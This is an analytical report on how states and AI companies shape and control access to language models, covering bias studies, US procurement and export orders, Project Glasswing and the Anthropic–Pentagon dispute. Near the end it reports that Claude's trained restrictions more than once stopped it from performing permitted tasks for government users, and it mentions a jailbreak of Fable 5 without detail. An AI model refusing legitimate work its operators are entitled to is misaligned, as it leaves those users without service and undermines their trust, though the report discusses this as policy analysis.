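At least one company seems to have built such requirements into its model, though it could have met them with a filter on its website. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites tests of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in which censorship persisted across languages and carried over to smaller models trained on R1's answers. A foreign weather office that downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on its own computers might therefore still get the censorship. Overt propaganda depended much more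 on language. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025) found about 1.5 times as many propagandistic answers in Chinese from R1 as from OpenAI's o3-mini-high. In English, it found only one such answer in 1,200 from R1 and two from o3-mini-high.

The United States government has tried to influence models through what it buys. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must be truthful, put accuracy and objectivity first and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them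 or can readily see them. A vendor can meet this last requirement by disclosing its system prompt or other documentation. The order does not restrict what companies sell to other customers.

In December 2025 the White House budget office (OMB) turned the order into purchasing rules. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires new contracts for language models to address the principles and gives agencies until March 2026 to update their procedures. Agencies may also ask whether any training took place abroad and whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's rules, which would reveal changes made to meet China's requirements. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Merve Hickok (2026),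 in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objected that it lets vendors evaluate themselves.

By late 2026 agencies were applying the policy with varying strictness. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, made a new contract clause mandatory on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause drops an earlier draft's ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" and calls for "reasonable efforts" by contractors to make models accurate and objective. The government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. The Pentagon issued contract templates a day after the clause took effect. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's memo describes compliance with the White House directives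 as mandatory.

An official who tests for ideology has to decide what counts as ideology. In FedScoop's article *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said the phrase could become a way to reject vendors over content the government dislikes. The executive order doesn't mention climate, but an agency could in principle treat a model's account of the causes of global warming as ideological. A company that wanted federal contracts might then soften that account for all its customers, because maintaining separate versions costs money.

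### Whether the developer's country predicts the answers

Chinese and American models seem to express similar values, which suggests that laws and post-training don't reliably give models a national outlook. Haslett and colleagues gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires that researchers had already used with thousands of people in both countries. One covers moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority, and the other asks how justifiable acts such as divorce or corporal punishment are. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, made only a small difference. On the second questionnaire, the Chinese models leaned less towards American answers than the American models did, but the difference was about a tenth the size of the overall leaning.

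Haslett and colleagues suggest that the models lean towards American answers because of both English-heavy training data and training methods that stress harmlessness. Their moral questionnaire separates the two nations poorly, since even the average of the Chinese answers was slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. Still, every model leaned towards Americans more strongly than that average did.

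*PowerBench* measured whether models help people gain power. Martorell and colleagues gave 12 American and 12 Chinese models requests from users who wanted to gain power, reduce someone else's or take someone else's for themselves, and varied the nationalities of the user and the person affected. When users wanted to reduce another party's power, the models' odds of refusing were about 17 per cent lower if that party was from the United States or an allied country and the user was from the opposing side than if the roles were reversed. Both Chinese and American models showed this bias, and the researchers detected no effect of the developer's country on its direction. The bias was small, with refusal rates for the two sides differing by at most 1.7 percentage points.

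Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, came closer to a question a ministry might ask. He described two international policies, a shared digital customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyber incidents, and asked four models to rate each out of 100. Each description stayed the same except for a sentence naming the policy's supporter. In half of the 640 trials, he also asked for a short justification. The table gives the average score without a justification, then with one.

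| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 / 82.2 | 78.6 / 82.5 | 66.6 / 70.2 | 63.2 / 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 / 72.0 | 72.0 / 72.0 | 54.5 / 53.9 | 56.9 / 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 / 85.0 | 83.0 / 81.2 | 49.9 / 69.2 | 36.2 / 52.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 85.2 / 74.8 | 83.5 / 74.5 | 84.8 / 61.5 | 81.0 / 47.8 |

The three American models marked down policies that China or Russia supported. DeepSeek, the only Chinese model, treated all four supporters about equally until Chupilkin asked for reasons, when it marked down China too. Some of this penalty may be reasonable, because it matters who sponsors a shared system if the sponsor could misuse or withdraw it. But the models applied the penalty without being asked to assess the sponsor, and a user who saw only the score would not know about it.

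These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different things. A model can share American views on divorce and still praise the Chinese Communist Party. The values survey that Haslett and colleagues used lacked Chinese responses on security and political regimes, so their comparison left out much of what Chinese law controls. Bladon and Bent measured how far post-training moved each model from its starting point, whereas Haslett and colleagues compared finished models. Post-training moved Zhipu's GLM towards China, for instance, but the finished model was still slightly against China.

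The language of the prompt matters too. Waight and colleagues found their effect by comparing answers in Chinese with answers in English, while the nationality tests in *PowerBench* used only English. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* that differences between models from different regions largely match differences between the regions' main languages. A model's origin affects its training data, the languages it supports and its moderation rules, so the causes are hard to separate.

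Forced choices and refusal rates also detect different kinds of bias. A forced choice can make a slight leaning look decisive, because the model has to blame one country even if it would normally blame both. When Bladon and Bent let Qwen write a sentence or two of explanation before choosing, it picked China only about half the time, although the probabilities behind its choices still favoured China. Refusal rates can miss a leaning. Martorell and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal only if it gave no significant help, so a model that gave Americans good advice and Indonesians poor advice would have appeared unbiased.

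### From answers to decisions

Together, the experiments make it likely that language models lean politically in some of their answers, particularly about governments that control their country's press and in those countries' languages. The developer's country is a poor predictor of which way a model leans, so a buyer cannot assume that a Chinese model will favour China on every question or that an American one will be neutral.

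None of the experiments tested a model that issues flood warnings or decides which power stations to run. Most weather models learn from measurements of pressure, wind and temperature rather than newspaper articles that could carry a political line. Even where a service uses a language model, the model may only word an alert that a fixed rainfall threshold has already triggered. In the state-media study, Chinese documents that mentioned the weather matched state articles at only about the average rate for the whole dataset, which is some reassurance about the text itself.

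Qwen's preference for China was strongest in scenarios about sovereignty, but on average it was about as strong on less politically charged subjects, including trade and humanitarian crises, as on the most charged ones. A model may therefore keep its leaning when the subject is technical or charitable. An official who asks a chatbot to compare two countries' warning systems could get a score that depends on the sponsor, as in Chupilkin's experiment. None of these studies measured whether such a score changes what the official buys, or whether a leaning in conversation carries over when a model operates equipment. Tests of opinions would miss an allegiance that a builder had deliberately hidden in its model. They would also miss the rainfall tool tuned for insurers, because its harm to farmers does not depend on an opinion about any country.

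## How control over access is used for advantage

Even if all of a model's answers are fair, its users can be vulnerable because someone else decides whether they can keep using it. Suppose a national weather office pays an American AI company for access to a language model that turns rainfall figures into warnings in three local languages. The model runs in a data centre that may belong to a separate cloud company, on chips designed by one firm and made by another. Every few months, the AI company replaces the model with a newer one. The office depends on all these firms and on the governments that can give them orders.

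| Link | Who can cut it | What the office loses |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The designer, the manufacturer and the governments that control their exports | New capacity and replacements, though installed chips keep working |
| Cloud | The data centre's owner, its home government and the government of the country where the data centre stands | Everything that runs there, at once |
| Model | The builder and its home government | The service, at once, unless the office has its own copy |
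| Updates and support | The builder and its home government | Accuracy and security, gradually |

The service stops at once if the office loses either the cloud or a hosted model. Buying each component from a different country therefore does not by itself protect the office, and may only increase the number of governments that can stop the service. The office is safer if it has a substitute for each component, such as a second cloud provider or its own copy of a model.

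### Observing users and shutting them out

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how states turn this kind of dependence into power. Networks that carry money, goods and information tend to develop hubs with far more connections than other points. A state with political authority over a hub can use it to gather information about its adversaries (the "panopticon effect") and to cut them off (the "chokepoint effect"). When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms that might have had no presence in America. The penalties still hurt because the United States is so important to the world's financial network.

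The state also needs domestic laws and agencies that let it give the hub such orders. In 2019, according to Farrell and Newman, the United States and its allies could both observe and exclude others in financial messaging, the system through which banks arrange transfers. On the internet, the United States could observe, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand the exclusion of another state.

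A hosted AI model makes both effects possible. The builder receives every request, and a ministry's requests may reveal what it is worried about or planning to buy. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, one of its most advanced models, so that it can investigate attempts to get round the model's safeguards. The purpose is sensible, but the same records would be valuable to an intelligence agency. Exclusion is technically even simpler, since the builder only has to close an account. Until June 2026, it was less clear whether the US government could order a builder to cut off everyone abroad.

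Farrell and Newman argue against a more optimistic view, which they attribute to Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, among others. In that view, networks have several hubs, participants depend on each other, and imbalances shrink as others fill the gaps. Both theories can be right about AI at different times. A user who loses access to a model needs a replacement immediately, even if several good substitutes will exist in two years.

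### Access by invitation

Anthropic itself was the first to restrict access to its most powerful models. On 7 April 2026 it unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, which could find flaws in software better than almost any human expert. Attackers could use the same skill to break into computers, so Anthropic offered the model only to chosen partners, who would use it to find and repair flaws in an arrangement called Project Glasswing. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that the partners were 12 American companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and another 40 organisations.

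Some of the benefit reached people who had no access. Mozilla patched 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser after a single evaluation with Mythos, and anyone who installed the update was safer. Such repairs to widely used software were close to a public good, even though the model itself was a club good. They help a bank less if its weaknesses are in software that only it uses, and banks and their regulators were among the first to complain.

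Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that, within ten days of the announcement, Indian payment companies had asked for access to test their own systems. A few days later, Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, called for all relevant institutions to have access "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among the named launch partners. If Mythos helped it repair its systems months before its European competitors could, restricting access for safety would also have given it a commercial advantage.

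The US government then limited the company's choice of partners. *Europe's finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks* (The Next Web) reports that by early May the White House had spent several weeks blocking a proposal to admit about 70 more organisations. It cited the risk of misuse and a lack of the secure facilities and monitoring that a larger group would need. The concern about misuse had some basis, because unauthorised users had gained access to the model soon after its limited launch. But the National Security Agency, which gathers intelligence for the US government, was using Mythos while no government in the European Union had access to it.

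Euro-area finance ministers discussed the problem on 4 May without reaching a solution. Not every regulator wanted immediate access. Switzerland's regulator warned that a rapid, broad release could itself endanger banks, because their security teams might be unable to handle everything the model found. Britain, meanwhile, was already running its own tests.

In early June Anthropic expanded the programme to about 200 organisations. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations* cites a Financial Times report that the new partners came from more than a dozen countries, including India, Japan and much of western Europe, and that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also gained access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that a successful attack on any partner's software could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more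 than 100 million people.

This criterion is based on need, which explains why large software companies came first. It also benefits Anthropic, because these companies are valuable customers and one of them, Amazon, is both a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power. The list of partners alone doesn't show whether need or commercial interest mattered more. The criterion disadvantages small countries, though, because an attack on the power grid of an island with a million inhabitants could never affect 100 million people.

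### The June 2026 export order

On 9 June Anthropic released two newer models built on the same underlying system. It limited Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a few Glasswing partners and released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any export or transfer of either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable both models for every customer, including Americans. Its other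 models stayed available.

Control over access was less precise in practice than in theory. A builder can tell accounts apart but may not know who is behind each one. An order aimed at foreigners therefore removed the models from everyone, which made the order hard for the United States to maintain. The government then solved that problem with a list of approved users.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex to his letter and for their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) counted more than 100 American institutions on the list, including large companies and government agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The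 controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. European officials and other allies said they were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners when the controls ended. As conditions of the release, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in its models, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to a New York Times report carried by the Deccan Herald. The department may reconsider if the company breaks its commitments or if "circumstances change". In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government computing power for its research and early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant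 to national security.

### The security case and the objections

The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the account of David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior adviser on AI, who said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In Sacks's account, the export order was a last resort against a company that put its product ahead of safety.

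Anthropic disputed the danger. It tested the examples in Amazon's report and found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. In one example, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, but its tests used specific tasks that others could repeat. If the results are right, blocking two models did little to keep the technique from attackers. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that stops the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers.

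Lawyers separately objected that export controls normally cover things that change hands, such as chips, blueprints or source code. A person who uses a hosted model receives answers but never the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the government's rules have treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cover remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not.

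Commerce could reply that access can amount to a transfer, because a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that engineers can sometimes work backwards from an ordinary finished program to its source code, yet giving the program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export. The letter's stated grounds were also odd, because it cited a rule about military-intelligence users from particular countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreign nationals from every country.

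These objections limit what the episode shows. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the government used a chokepoint before anyone had settled whether it had the legal institutions to do so. Rozenshtein considered the legal basis at least plausible, unlike that of the Pentagon's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company obeyed within hours, so a customer abroad would have lost the models just as quickly even if a court had later found the order unlawful.

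The order does not clearly fit the definition of capture. The US government had not promised these models to the world, and preventing cyberattacks protects foreigners as well as Americans. The sequence of releases is more suggestive of capture, since American institutions regained access to Mythos 5 first, but officials may simply have found them easier to vet. Semafor had reported that the administration was worried about a Glasswing partner with links to China. A Commerce Department spokesman mentioned both motives when he said that the department's work had kept America "the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security".

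The government could use the same kind of letter against a model that a company had sincerely promised to every flood-prone country, so such a promise depends on the company's home government as well as on the company. A weather office that used Fable 5 to write warnings could have switched to one of Anthropic's older models on 12 June, but it would have had to do so on a Friday evening without notice.

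### From one order to informal licensing

The restrictions soon reached OpenAI, which launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of the partial release, to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the launch but had not expected such a small group. The company complied because it believed this was the quickest way to a broad release, but it objected that the process kept the best tools from "users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners who need them". The administration approved a general launch on 8 July.

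The case weakens the suspicion that the government was only punishing Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. It also suggests that the June order changed how other companies behaved. OpenAI received a request rather than an order, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's models.

An executive order of 2 June had described government review of new models as voluntary and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that a "de facto" licensing system emerged anyway (*The Many Open Questions*, Conner 2026, in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security). The Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives his reasoning, which is that no single step amounts to licensing, but the government now decides which standards a model must meet, who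 gets it early and when the public may have it. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects that one president can exercise this power in secret, without authority from Congress.

"Licensing" may even be too generous a word for a foreign buyer's situation, because an ordinary licensing law would let the buyer read the criteria and estimate its chances. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government has published neither the review framework nor its criteria for approving organisations. She thinks that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, and that officials could publish the capabilities that trigger a review while keeping their tests secret, much as export rules for computing hardware have long used public performance limits. Conner's list of open questions in October still included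 whether the framework restricts sharing with foreign governments.

*Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, a paper by the French advisory council Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, observes that the American approach has come to resemble the Chinese one, with the state asserting control over private developers. Even an ally that trusts Washington more than Beijing has reason to ask both suppliers who can switch a service off.

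### Exporting the whole stack

A state can also use its control over access to promote its technology, so that more countries rely on it. Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which President Trump signed in July 2025, created the American AI Exports Program. Its stated aims are to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

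The order invites groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages, which must include chips and servers, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care or farming. Each proposal must name its target countries, say who will build, own and operate the data centres, and list the federal support it wants. The Commerce Department selects packages after consulting other departments, and the winners get priority for help such as loans and loan guarantees. Every package must comply with American export controls and rules on end users, which excludes some customers.

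The program has drawn 78 applications. This shows that companies want the government's support, but it is little evidence of demand abroad, because the applicants are sellers.

A package could be very useful to a country that cannot finance a data centre or hire people to assemble one from parts. It would also place every link in the table above under the legal authority of one government. Fewer states could then stop the service, but a dispute with Washington could affect all the links at once. Terms that let the buyer replace a part, for instance by running a different model on the same chips, would protect it. The order does not require packages to offer such terms or to guarantee continued service during a dispute.

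The program is open about its purpose, so favouring American suppliers is not capture in itself. It could become capture if a consortium presented its package as a climate or disaster service for the recipient's population and then degraded the service to lock the country in.

Promoting AI exports and restricting access to them also work against each other. War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy publication, ran the argument that every unpredictable pause in American access pushes governments and companies towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. A state that wants foreign customers therefore has some reason to restrict access sparingly. That restraint is limited, since the US government issued the June order eleven months after it started its export campaign.

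### What open weights give away

The main alternative to relying on a builder's servers is running a copy of the model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A weather office that had downloaded an open model before June 2026 and ran it on its own computers could have kept using it despite a letter like the one Anthropic received. The builder also would not see the office's requests, so a local copy removes both the chokepoint and the panopticon.

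Publishing a model openly is the most credible commitment a builder can make about access to that version, but the builder can still keep the next version private, stop repairing faults or attach a stricter licence to new releases. If thousands of engineers have built tools around the model's format, the builder also has influence over technical standards without owning any of their computers. Large models need many advanced chips, so a government that controls chip exports still has some power over who can run them.

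A frozen copy of a model loses value faster in some jobs than in others. A copy that translates storm warnings may remain adequate for years, but one that defends a power grid against hackers may be dangerously out of date within months, because the attackers will have newer models.

Governments have begun to build on Chinese open models. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. One SEA-LION version released in late 2025 is based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Other versions are based on models from Google and Meta. In Japan, the company ABEJA adapted Qwen for Japanese with support from a government programme for domestic AI.

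Versions of SEA-LION have been built from different models, which is good evidence that open weights leave the user with a choice. Singapore can keep using the Qwen version if Alibaba stops publishing, and it can build its next version from another company's model. The Qwen version does inherit whatever Alibaba's training put into the weights, so a national model needs testing for leanings that its own developers did not intend.

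Chinese open models have also become popular with programmers. An article in Lawfare reports that on OpenRouter, a platform that directs requests to different companies' models, they rose from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and probably care a lot about price, so the figure overstates China's share of AI use as a whole. The growth still supports Keohane and Nye's expectation that new hubs will appear. The article also suggests that American limits on chip exports may have accelerated China's progress, but this is harder to establish because nobody can observe how Chinese companies would have done without the limits.

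Some analysts argue that Beijing now treats this openness as statecraft. Official policy supports that reading. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for open-source projects with international influence and encouraged universities to give students credit for contributing to them. China presents open AI as an offering to the world, alongside its proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. The United States sees the same opportunity. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards.

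However, companies also have commercial reasons to publish their models. A company whose models trail the leaders' can charge little for access, so it gives up little by giving them away, and it gains users and outside improvements in return. By the same reasoning, openness should become less attractive to Chinese companies if their models take the lead. Singapore and Japan can rely on the versions they have downloaded, but they would be unwise to assume that the best Chinese models will always be open.

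Recipients can benefit from a model even if it was published for strategic reasons. If China publishes a good model to gain influence, a foreign weather office that can use it for free, adapt it and keep it permanently may be better off than with a generous promise of access to a superior American service. But publication suits some systems much better than others. If a model with Mythos's ability to break into computers were published, nobody could withdraw it, however much harm it did. A published rainfall model is far less dangerous, so a builder that keeps one on its own servers cannot easily justify this by citing the risks of Mythos.

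## How a system built for one purpose is put to another

A builder can put a model to a use that a weather office never expected, even while the office keeps its access on the same terms. A rainfall model is hard to repurpose this way because it can do little besides predict rain. A general-purpose language model is easier to repurpose because users set its task by what they type. The same weights can summarise climate research for one customer, sort intercepted messages for another and compare plans for an air strike for a third, without the builder paying for training again.

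Claude already has a similar range of uses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses in American national security agencies (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026).

A builder can limit what a model is used for by training it to refuse certain tasks, monitoring requests and blocking some of them, or requiring customers to accept a usage policy. The commercial version of Claude has all of these limits. They are looser in Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude Gov's monitoring cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see its results. Its usage policy is purely contractual, so the two parties can rewrite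 it in a week without changing the model.

A system can be put to a new use without being captured. The users of a flood service lose nothing if its builder also sells the underlying model to an army, and the sales may even help pay for the service. But users could lose a great deal if the builder moved its chips and engineers to military work in the flood season, or reused their data. Detailed maps of bridges, ports and power stations help a flood model show what is at risk, and would help a military planner for the same reason. A government that had supplied those maps for flood warnings could fairly call that reuse capture.

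### Rewriting the rules

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. The company then removed those words but kept a ban on using its tools to develop weapons or harm people. A spokesman told The Intercept (2024) that OpenAI wanted universal principles ordinary users could remember, and that some national security work fitted its mission. He declined to say whether the new rule against harm covered all military use. In a CNBC report carried by NBC San Diego, an OpenAI executive said the old wording had seemed to rule out uses that many people would welcome.

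In a later account of its approach, OpenAI gave examples of national security uses. It was helping cyber defenders through DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and working on biology with Los Alamos National Laboratory. It also mentioned staff at the US aid agency who used ChatGPT to reduce administrative work, which makes the category broad enough to include most things a government does.

Google's change went further. In 2018, after employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, it adopted principles that ruled out using AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) reports that Google now promises "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence instead, in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. James Manyika and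 Demis Hassabis, the executives who announced the change, said that the technology had evolved rapidly since 2018. They also argued that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on goals including national security.

These reasons have some force, since a ban on all military work would stop a builder from helping army engineers plan flood relief. But Google replaced a rule that outsiders could check with a standard it interprets itself. Neither company had to retrain a model to widen what it would sell.

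### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

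That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but wanted assurances on those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Amodei gave a different reason for each exception. He objected to surveillance because the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent such surveillance. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them.

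A Pentagon spokesman, quoted by DW, replied that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two sides disagreed more about who should have the power to rule out such uses than about whether the military planned them.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

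The formal designation of 3 March was narrower. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The two sides were still in contact. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei that they were "very close". The military also kept using Claude in the war with Iran, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

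The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts. It won in California in August and lost in Washington in September.

| | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
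| What that party might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product, even without a bad motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the laws. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* notes that the Washington judges accepted the California court's finding that Anthropic had no hostile motive, but held that the 2018 law did not require one. The courts do contradict each other on the Pentagon's motive. Judge Rita Lin in California found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, while the Washington majority found no causal link between the company's public advocacy and its exclusion.

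On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later 17 former national security officials supported the request, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he made the formal determination that was supposed to justify it. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant one, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion remains in force in the meantime, and on 20 November Michael repeated on television that Anthropic was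 "definitely" a supply-chain risk. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, found the administration divided over the company.

### Whether a supplier's influence is a security risk

A commander who relies on a model needs to know that it will do what he asks, but the supplier has decided what the model learned. The Pentagon's case therefore does not depend on Anthropic being hostile. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's conclusion that the Pentagon could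 reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly argued that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses.

The facts support the argument only weakly. One of the refusals occurred when the federal disease control agency was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government had by then dropped its claim of a back door. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version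 before use.

The remaining concerns are the next version, which Anthropic will train, and behaviour that tests might miss. These are reasonable, but they apply to every supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The majority answered that Anthropic had shown it was willing to use its influence, while its competitors had accepted the Pentagon's terms. That seems a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier for weapons systems, which even Judge Lin agreed it was free to do. It is a weaker reason to ban Claude from all of the department's contract work, including tasks that neither exception covered.

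The same reasoning applies well beyond weapons. The National Law Review's analysis suggests that the ruling could cover any software company that can send out updates or cut off a customer for not paying. A foreign ministry that uses an American or Chinese model has at least as much reason for concern as the Pentagon, and is usually much less able to test what it receives.

The ruling creates an awkward choice for a builder that wants to keep its model to a stated purpose. A restriction that exists only in a contract is hard to enforce, because the builder may not see what the customer does. Training the restriction into the model works better, but a government can now treat that as grounds for exclusion. The former officials expect developers to respond by building in fewer safeguards.

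### Compulsion, ownership and large customers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies prioritise national defence orders. Amodei called it contradictory to threaten Anthropic with both this law and a supply-chain designation, because the law would treat Claude as essential while the designation would treat Anthropic as a danger. A government could believe that it needs a product but cannot trust the supplier, though banning the product would then be an odd remedy. Hegseth chose the designation, so no court has decided whether the act can force a developer to remove a model's restrictions. Chinese developers have less room to refuse, at least on paper, because the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work.

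Ownership is a less visible way to change what a system is used for. In an article for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, S. Yash Kalash argues that governments are already beginning to partly nationalise AI through equity stakes, subsidies, procurement and control of computing power. He thinks small public stakes could give citizens a share of the gains and help pay for computing that researchers can use.

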